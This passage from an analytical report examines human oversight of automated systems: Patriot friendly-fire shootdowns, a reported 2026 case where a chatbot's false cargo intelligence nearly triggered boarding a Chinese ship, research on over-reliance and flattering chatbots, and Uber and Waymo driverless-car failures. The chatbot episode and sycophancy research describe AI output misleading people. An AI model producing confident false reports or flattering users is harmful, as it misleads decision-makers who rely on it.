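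In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and an operator must act to launch a missile. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. These modes are close to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot, along with the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, as a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself under defined conditions.

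### The Tornado

The fullest official account of the first shooting is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet.

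A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The summary lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew, not the computer, decided to launch.

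Four possible safeguards had already failed by then:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado coming down to land fitted them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that the cockpit did not display. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the flight, but there is no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the whole mission.
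- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes into this battery. They might not have saved the aircraft, since a power failure could have silenced every kind of reply.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

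The IFF query was also a weaker check than it seems, because the computer's criteria already included the lack of an IFF reply. When the crew queried the track and got no reply, they were counting the same evidence twice. They lacked the independent evidence that the Tornado's planned route, a call from the battalion or the picture from another radar would have provided.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry. It concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The best available check was to wait and watch. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had also taught them to recognise generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. A crew that believed the symbol had a good reason not to wait,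 because a real anti-radiation missile would have killed them.

The aircrew were no better informed. There was a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure, and the inquiry found the instructions misleading. The planners who set the routes into the base had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

The Register (2004) quoted a description of the soldiers as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. But according to the inquiry, they were fully trained and followed their rules of engagement, which suggests that the training and rules were more at fault than the soldiers. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

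The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to exchange a test query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The test would probably have been enough to save the Tornado, assuming the fault was present from the start, and it required no change to Patriot. Narrower criteria would have helped other friendly aircraft too, including any whose IFF failed during a mission.

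### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official who has written a history of autonomous weapons, says that the track was false, probably caused by interference between Patriot radars, and that the missiles homed in on White's aircraft near where the computer had predicted its target would be.

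According to Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing. When an order came to bring the launchers to ready, the system fired at once. The mode and the launcher status were separate settings, and in this combination, an order to prepare the launchers had the effect of an order to fire. The crew could veto a launch, but they had almost no time to do so once the launchers were ready. More time would have helped only if someone had a reason to doubt the track, and a ghost track looks the same on the screen as a real one.

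In semi-automatic mode, the crew would have had to make one more decision. That might have saved White, but the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado had agreed to fire. A pause is useful only if the person can use it to do something, such as ask a neighbouring battery whether it can see the same missile.

### Why trust that suits one war is dangerous in another

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft and very few enemy missiles.

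A little arithmetic shows why the mixture matters so much. Suppose the system recognises every real missile, but also labels a fraction *f* of friendly aircraft as missiles, and suppose its radar tracks *N* friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. The share of missile labels that are correct is then

1 / (1 + *N* × *f*).

In a hypothetical example, the system mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If aircraft and missiles are equally common, 99.9 percent of its missile labels are correct, so an operator who fires at all of them is almost always right. If there are 1,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, only half the labels are correct, even though the system is as accurate as before. Narrower criteria that reduced the error to one in 10,000 would raise the share of correct labels to 91 percent. A crew could therefore follow its experience and training and still be badly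 wrong.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, looks back on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. After the 2003 shootings, Hawley led the Army's internal effort to make operators more vigilant, and attributes the deaths to human and machine failures together. Hawley shares Bainbridge's doubts about people as supervisors of automation, and argues that a crew needs real expertise, beyond a set of drills, to recognise when the machine is wrong. Exercises in which every symbol is a genuine missile teach the opposite. A crew that trains regularly with false tracks would learn what they look like and, perhaps more usefully, would get used to the idea that they occur. (Too many false alarms in daily work cause the reverse problem, which sepsis alerts in hospitals illustrate.)

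Better equipment has not ended such accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook several F/A-18s from its own strike group for missiles fired by Yemen's Houthis and shot at two of the jets. According to iNFOnews, the crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit, and the ship stopped the other missile shortly before impact. The Navy's heavily redacted report mostly blamed poor training in the ship's combat centre and overreliance on technology that had already caused problems. Because the ship could call off a missile in flight, the sailors had a little time to correct their decision to fire on the second jet.

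### The report on a Chinese ship's cargo

In September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN an episode from that spring, during the US war with Iran. Their account rests on four anonymous people familiar with the matter, and no official has confirmed it. Combining it with the details given by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the events ran as follows:

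1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and similar data, and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
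3. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn this conclusion into an intelligence report in the standard format.
4. The report circulated within the military, which began to plan an interception.
5. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, according to two of the sources. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air.
6. Just before the operation, officials looked more deeply into the report. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

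CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and judged that it "almost started a war". Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's more cautious statement that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked armed conflict.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a defence official who neither confirmed nor denied the account, telling the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

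If the account is accurate, the analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers might doubt a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but the same claim in a standard intelligence report looks like the work of someone who has compared the sources. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the error look authoritative in this way. Military readers' common ground included assumptions about how a colleague produces such a report, and they did not know that the analyst had departed from them.

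After that, more people relied on the claim without adding any evidence. A planner who sees three offices acting on a report may think each has confirmed it, when all three are repeating one chatbot's answer. The Patriot crew made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when they treated the missing IFF reply as new confirmation.

Nobody can say whether an analyst without a chatbot would have done better. Intelligence services made mistakes about Chinese cargo long before they had AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The chatbot seems to have reduced the effort involved. One analyst could combine two kinds of source, draw a conclusion and produce a polished report without the slow work during which a colleague might have objected. One of CNN's sources similarly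 said that AI lets people reach a bad idea faster.

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes the industry researcher Tian Feng, who recommends the traditional practice of checking a claim against several sources. But CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence services use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. The check that stopped the boarding party therefore seems to have depended on particular officials choosing to make it.

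### Measures to make people check

Experiments suggest that putting a warning on the front of every AI-assisted report would help less than one might hope.

Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a randomised online experiment with 400 people. The participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test or estimated numbers from images. For each question, they gave their own answer, then saw advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and answered again. The researchers tested three ways of presenting the advice. One added a disclaimer about relying on the model, another highlighted the uncertain parts, and the third left the model's answer implicit, so participants had to work it out.

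The aim was appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The three measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some situations, people also became more confident after wrongly following or wrongly rejecting the model's advice.

A warning can reduce one kind of mistake and still be of no use if it makes people warier without making them better at telling good advice from bad. For example, if the advice is right on 80 of 100 questions, someone who always follows it gets 80 right. After a warning, they might reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers and find the correct ones themselves, but also reject 15 of the 80 right answers and get those questions wrong. Their score would then fall to 75.

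Too little reliance on the system can be fatal in an air-defence battery, because a crew that learned from the Tornado shootdown to distrust every missile symbol would eventually ignore a real missile. An intelligence office can be more suspicious, because rejecting a true report usually causes only a delay while someone checks it again.

Other findings suggest that people do not check much when left to themselves. In March 2026, Defense One (2026) reported on research at the Wharton business school, published that January, in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Defense One also described Princeton research on chatbots that flatter their users, which gave people false confidence and kept them inside the views they already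 held. Such flattery could reinforce an analyst's suspicion of a ship, though CNN did not report how the analyst phrased the question.

The online experiment used law-school puzzles, which are very different from the work of a military headquarters, and its participants had neither an analyst's training nor an analyst's responsibilities. Even so, the results favour measures that make a wrong answer easier to recognise over measures that only tell people to be careful. For the ship, the relevant line of the manifest could be printed beside the claim about the cargo, in the original and in translation, so that a reader could check the claim in a few seconds. A second analyst could also examine the raw material before seeing the chatbot's conclusion. The participants in the experiment also answered first without advice, and that alone did not protect them, so someone else should compare the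 second analyst's independent answer with the chatbot's.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, still in force in early 2026, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, although people often read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions. Developers must test them realistically. The controls must show the system's status and be understandable to trained operators, who must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must normally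 review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it.

The directive exempts some weapons from that senior review, including operator-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. Automatic fire like Patriot's is the standard example. What counts as "appropriate" therefore depends on the situation, and a commander may exercise the relevant judgement when deciding to switch on the automatic mode, long before any particular target appears.

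This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the requirement hard to test. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado literally exercised human judgement, and so did the officers who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship. In addition, the directive covers weapons, which excludes a chatbot that helps an analyst write a report. Schuler points out that the Pentagon has broader principles for such tools, which require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and their users to exercise appropriate judgement. These principles require an analyst to be responsible but don't specify what the analyst must check.

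The gap matters more as AI enters the earlier stages of an attack. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted data during the Iran war to flag potential targets for commanders. The commander decides, but from a list that AI helped produce. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to speed up military use of AI, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Ornedo quotes a CNN source who complained that there was no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or the killing of friendly troops.

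ARI, a US advocacy group, wants autonomous weapons certified before the military awards a contract. It argues that a weapon's design largely determines how much oversight is possible, so operators cannot add it later. The Tornado shootdown partly supports this, because nobody in the battery could have rewritten the computer's criteria that night. But the missing IFF codes and the radio equipment still in transit were deployment failures, which certification years earlier would not have caught.

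### When missiles arrive faster than people can decide

The case for automatic fire is strongest when an enemy launches many missiles at once. Suppose 20 missiles will hit a base within a minute, and an operator needs 10 seconds to examine each one and approve a shot. The operator can deal with six, and the other 14 get through. If each decision took 5 seconds, eight would still get through. More operators would help, but dividing the targets among them also takes time. In practice the operator would stop examining the targets and press the button 20 times, and approval would become a formality. Approval steps for software agents can become formalities in a similar way.

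Requiring human approval for every shot therefore means accepting that some defenders will die waiting for it. That is a lot to accept for a check that did not save the Tornado. It would be easier to justify if people were reliably better than the computer at recognising friendly aircraft, but they can add little within a minute when they have the same screen and the same lack of reply from the aircraft.

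Still, the argument for automatic fire in a mass attack does not justify leaving it on all the time. In 2003 friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, and a mode designed for the rare mass attack put those aircraft at constant risk. A person is most needed to decide when to allow automatic fire, in which part of the sky and against which classes of target. A commander has minutes or hours to make that decision and can consult the flight schedule. The battery could remain in semi-automatic mode until another radar confirms an attack, and return to that mode afterwards. The commander would have reason to take extra care when a large friendly formation is on its way home.

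This arrangement would fail if a surprise attack began while the battery was waiting for confirmation. The risk depends on how well other radars cover the area and how quickly they can pass on a warning, and commanders can measure both in advance. The risk is greatest for a battery that has lost contact with its headquarters, because it is more exposed to surprise and less able to recognise friendly aircraft. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in this position, and restoring its communications would have reduced both dangers, whichever mode it was in.

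## Driverless cars: the safety driver at Uber and the remote helpers at Waymo

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge a warning, but a person responsible for a driverless car may have less than four seconds and no warning. Companies have used people to back up these cars in two main ways. At Uber, a safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road constantly and take over in an emergency. At Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, nobody sits at the wheel, and people in distant offices respond when a car sends a request for help.

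Uber's reliance on a safety driver failed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car killed a pedestrian while its driver was looking at a phone. Waymo's system does not depend on anyone watching, but its use of remote helpers has failed in other ways. In Austin, a helper gave a car a wrong answer about a school bus, and during a power cut in San Francisco, so many cars requested help at once that the helpers fell behind.

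### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. One Uber employee sat in the driver's seat. The company required the driver to watch the road, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

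NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what followed from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; class "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Class "other", standing still | Looking down |
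| 4.2 | Class "vehicle", standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Class "vehicle", travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Class "bicycle", standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Class "bicycle", travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Class "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
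| 1.2 | Class "bicycle", fully in the car's path; one-second delay before any braking begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Driver's steering switches the system off | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors therefore detected the woman in time, but the software did not predict her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from scratch. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. As a result, it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects and did not recognize that any of them was crossing. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only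 after continuously classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

Once the software recognised the emergency, its braking rules made things worse. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system waited one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, or very abruptly. During that second it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the driver could take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

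Uber relied on the driver as the main protection in an emergency, but the system handed over to the driver without notice. No alert sounded when the one-second delay began, and even an alert at that moment would have come too late to stop the car, which needed 2.1 seconds of full braking. The useful sign of trouble came earlier, when the software kept changing its classification of an object close to the car's lane. The driver could not see this because the dashboard tablet displayed only the route and the car's movement. An alert at every change would have produced a great many alarms, but the car could have slowed down while the classification was unstable.

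The NTSB thinks an attentive driver could have saved the woman. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on she was where a driver would normally look. After subtracting the braking time, a driver had just under two seconds to notice her and react. A driver who spotted her earlier, in the bend, would have had up to about four seconds. This was enough time for a driver who was watching, but it left little room for hesitation.

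### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the two systems conflicted.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems active, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes the result look better, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got a similar outcome on a track with a moving dummy. In the simulation the warning sounded 2.5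 seconds before impact, which would have left a driver only 0.4 seconds to start braking in time to stop. The automatic braking was therefore much more useful than the warning.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Uber had started testing on public roads before solving either problem.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, the driver watched the road while a colleague recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally as part of the job, with no colleague there to spot a hazard.

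The change probably weakened supervision too. Uber encouraged staff to report colleagues who broke the rules, and managers usually checked the video from the inward-facing camera only after such a report. A driver who worked alone had no colleague in the car to report violations. A driver would also probably not stream a television show for a whole shift beside a co-worker who was supposed to be watching the same road.

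### Why people stop watching

The driver's phone was streaming a show throughout the trip. The inward-facing camera recorded the driver looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The driver glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little because it rarely fails. Citing research from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents, it concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice a failure when one occurs.

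Suppose, for example, that a car needs rescuing on one loop in 1,000. A driver who completes 73 loops, as the Tempe driver had done in self-driving mode, has a 93 percent chance of never having to rescue it. A driver who never has to will have seen no harm from looking at the phone and no benefit from watching the road. Every day, that experience gives the driver a reason to ignore a rule against phones.

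The driver in Tempe had divided their attention from the start of the trip, since the show had started before the car left the garage. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since the driver last took control, so this was different from the gradual loss of attention behind the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described. Shorter shifts would help with tiredness but do little about a settled habit of looking away. The driver still chose to look away, despite training and a clear rule against it. But Uber's safety plan depended on hundreds of employees making the right choice every minute of every shift.

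### What driver monitoring can change

Uber already had cameras pointing at its drivers, but it hardly used them. Between April 2017 and February 2018 managers identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Most checks followed a complaint, so these figures don't show how common violations were.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that monitored the driver's attention while the car was moving. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report. This system might not have prevented the crash. The driver's last glance away from the road began about six seconds before impact. If a chime had sounded after three seconds, three seconds would have remained, and a full stop took 2.1 seconds. That would have left the driver only 0.9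 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking, though braking later would still have reduced the speed of the impact.

The system would more likely have helped by acting on earlier glances. Seven of the 23 glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and the 26.5-second glance came on the previous loop. If the system had sounded a chime and sent a report each time, a driver could hardly have kept looking away for long. A supervisor who saw the reports could have taken the driver off the road before the next shift.

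That is a reason to monitor safety drivers, but it doesn't measure how much monitoring helps. The NTSB concluded only that adding the cameras and the second person "begins to address" the weaknesses in supervision. Uber had also restored the Volvo's braking, removed the one-second delay and cut its test speed to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so even a perfect safety record afterward could not have shown how much the cameras contributed. Cameras also measure where someone is looking, and people can look at a road without taking it in.

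Uber's software changes would more clearly have made a difference in this crash. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. The test was favourable because Uber had already studied the crash, but the result shows that the new version would have relied much less on the driver.

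### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo avoids the problem of sustained attention by not asking anyone to keep watch. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people support their vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it, and Waymo gave a similar reply. Waymo calls its remote staff "remote assistance agents", but "helpers" avoids confusion with machine agents.

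According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a request works as follows:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do so even when its software could proceed with confidence.
2. A system passes the question to a free helper who holds a certificate for that kind of request.
3. The helper reviews the situation and answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle. On average the car has its answer within seconds.
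4. The car's software uses the advice or rejects it. For example, it may delay a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is approaching.
5. The helper returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

The car handles steering, braking and collision avoidance throughout, so nobody has to take over at the last second. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These delays matter little when a helper is answering a question, though they would matter a great deal for remote steering. The one exception to giving only advice is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

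In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one helper for about 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. One helper can cover this many cars because most cars need no help most of the time. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before a helper answers.

Officially, the car makes the decisions, but in practice who decides depends on the type of question. If the car can work out the answer while it waits, it does not need the helper. For some questions, however, it stays where it is until the helper replies, and the reply determines what it does next.

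### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, and Texas law required drivers to stop. The Waymo was the first oncoming vehicle to stop.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car sent a remote helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

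In Tempe the software failed and the safety driver did not correct it. In Austin the car had already acted correctly when a remote helper's answer led it to make a mistake. Waymo's cars can reject advice, but this one had little basis for doing so, because it had requested help with a question its software had not settled.

The NTSB has not yet explained the helper's mistake. The images may have been unclear, or the helper may have answered too fast. Waymo measures its helpers on correctness and handling time. When a helper makes a mistake, Waymo suspends their certification until they have retrained. Retraining may make that helper more careful, but it does not prevent the car from acting on another wrong answer.

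If a helper wrongly says that the signals are active, the car waits for a minute or so, but if the helper wrongly says that they are not, the car may drive towards a child. A car could therefore wait after a single "yes" but require two separate helpers to say "no" before it moves. This would fail if both helpers saw the same poor image, and it would increase the number of requests.

The helper's mistake is separate from a software fault that produced very similar behaviour. A media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September prompted the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to open its first investigation in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the defective cars could slow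 down or stop for a bus and then pass it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arms were out.

Incidents continued after the update. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under examination happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case in Austin on 25 March 2026.

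A bystander can't tell the software defect from a helper's mistake, because in both cases the car stops and then drives on. Only the record of the exchange between car and helper can distinguish them. The NTSB's preliminary account documents a helper's part only in the 12 January event, so it would be unfair to blame helpers for the others. It would also be wrong to assume that better software would have prevented the 12 January event, since the car had stopped correctly before it contacted the helper.

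### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation surged, which created a backlog.

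In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline:

- By noon, some signals in the city were out. For the next few hours the cars had no notable trouble.
- At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling cars to its depots, because its own buildings were losing power.
- At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. Some cars stood at dark intersections, waiting for answers.
- At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up the removal of cars.

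Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark signals. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, probably counted stops as cars when it referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, since only 829 cars were in the area.

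At least three of the cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to report blocked roads to Waymo. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

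Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Even if a helper correctly tells a car to proceed, it can't move while another Waymo is in front of it. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if both the cars and the helpers treat each car as independent.

### Why the backlog grew so fast

The number of waiting requests changes each minute by

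requests per minute − helpers × (60 ÷ seconds per answer).

Suppose a fleet sends 10 requests a minute and each takes a helper 30 seconds on average. That is enough work to keep five helpers constantly busy, but the company employs ten because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive independently and answer times follow an exponential distribution, as queueing models usually assume, only about 4 percent of requests have to wait, so the operation looks generously staffed to a manager.

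Then the power fails and requests rise tenfold, to 100 a minute. Ten helpers can answer 20 a minute, so the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 40 minutes for an answer, even though no helper has slowed down or made a mistake.

A real backlog would stop growing sooner, because a car waiting at one intersection does not send a new question from the next. But it would stop only when almost the entire fleet was standing still. Waymo's own numbers allow a rough estimate of the wait, again at 30 seconds per question. If all 829 cars had asked one question at the same moment, and 70 helpers had worked only on that city, the last car would have waited about six minutes. It might then have had to ask again a block later, at the next dark signal.

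Handling 100 requests a minute would take 50 helpers instead of 10, or answers in 6 seconds instead of 30. A company is unlikely to pay 40 extra people to wait for a rare power cut, and rushing answers would make mistakes like the one in Austin more likely. It would be better for the cars to send fewer requests. Hundreds of them were sending versions of the same question, and one person who knew that the power was out could have answered most of them at once.

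Acting quickly also matters. In the example, each minute of delay adds 80 requests, which ten helpers would need four minutes to clear even if no new ones arrived. San Francisco's signals had been going dark for about five hours before the surge, and Waymo took another 55 minutes to suspend its service. Waymo had plenty of time to prepare, but the first warning signs did not lead it to change how the cars asked for help.

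A car that gets no answer also needs something better to do than stand still. Aurora says that an unanswered truck should remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. A stationary robotaxi may be safe for its passenger while it blocks an ambulance, so the fallback has to take other road users into account. (How long to wait before trying something else is a calculation that Electric Elves made explicit.)

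### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had introduced a way to prioritize urgent operational problems and had given its hotline staff more training.

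Marking the region is the most useful of these changes because it deals with the cause of the surge, and the alert helps people do it sooner. Individual intersections still require judgement. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some of them, and marking the region does not help a car interpret an officer's signals. If Waymo removes the routine checks, helpers will have more time for such cases, but the cars must still distinguish them from an ordinary dark signal. Waymo has published no test of the new arrangement under a similar load.

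Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a different safeguard in its reply to Senator Markey. The company monitors how busy its helpers are and can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis limits requests for help before the queue grows out of control. This works best when the company acts early, because a car already stuck in traffic cannot easily leave service.

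### Rules on remote staffing

Regulators have said little about how many helpers a fleet needs. California requires training for remote staff, a rule Zoox cites in its letter, and a state law, AB 1777, covers how companies deal with emergency crews, including orders to keep cars away from an emergency scene. Neither rule sets how many helpers must be on duty.

In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published the results of his inquiry and described a patchwork of safety practices across the industry. In the full report, the office argues that a car with nobody inside needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup at the wheel. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had similarly asked NHTSA to require safety reports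 from companies testing on public roads and to check that they monitored their safety drivers adequately.

Outsiders also lack the information to judge. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, refused to say how many cars had stalled in San Francisco. Waymo released the figure three weeks later. At the March hearing, it would not disclose its ratio of helpers to cars or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

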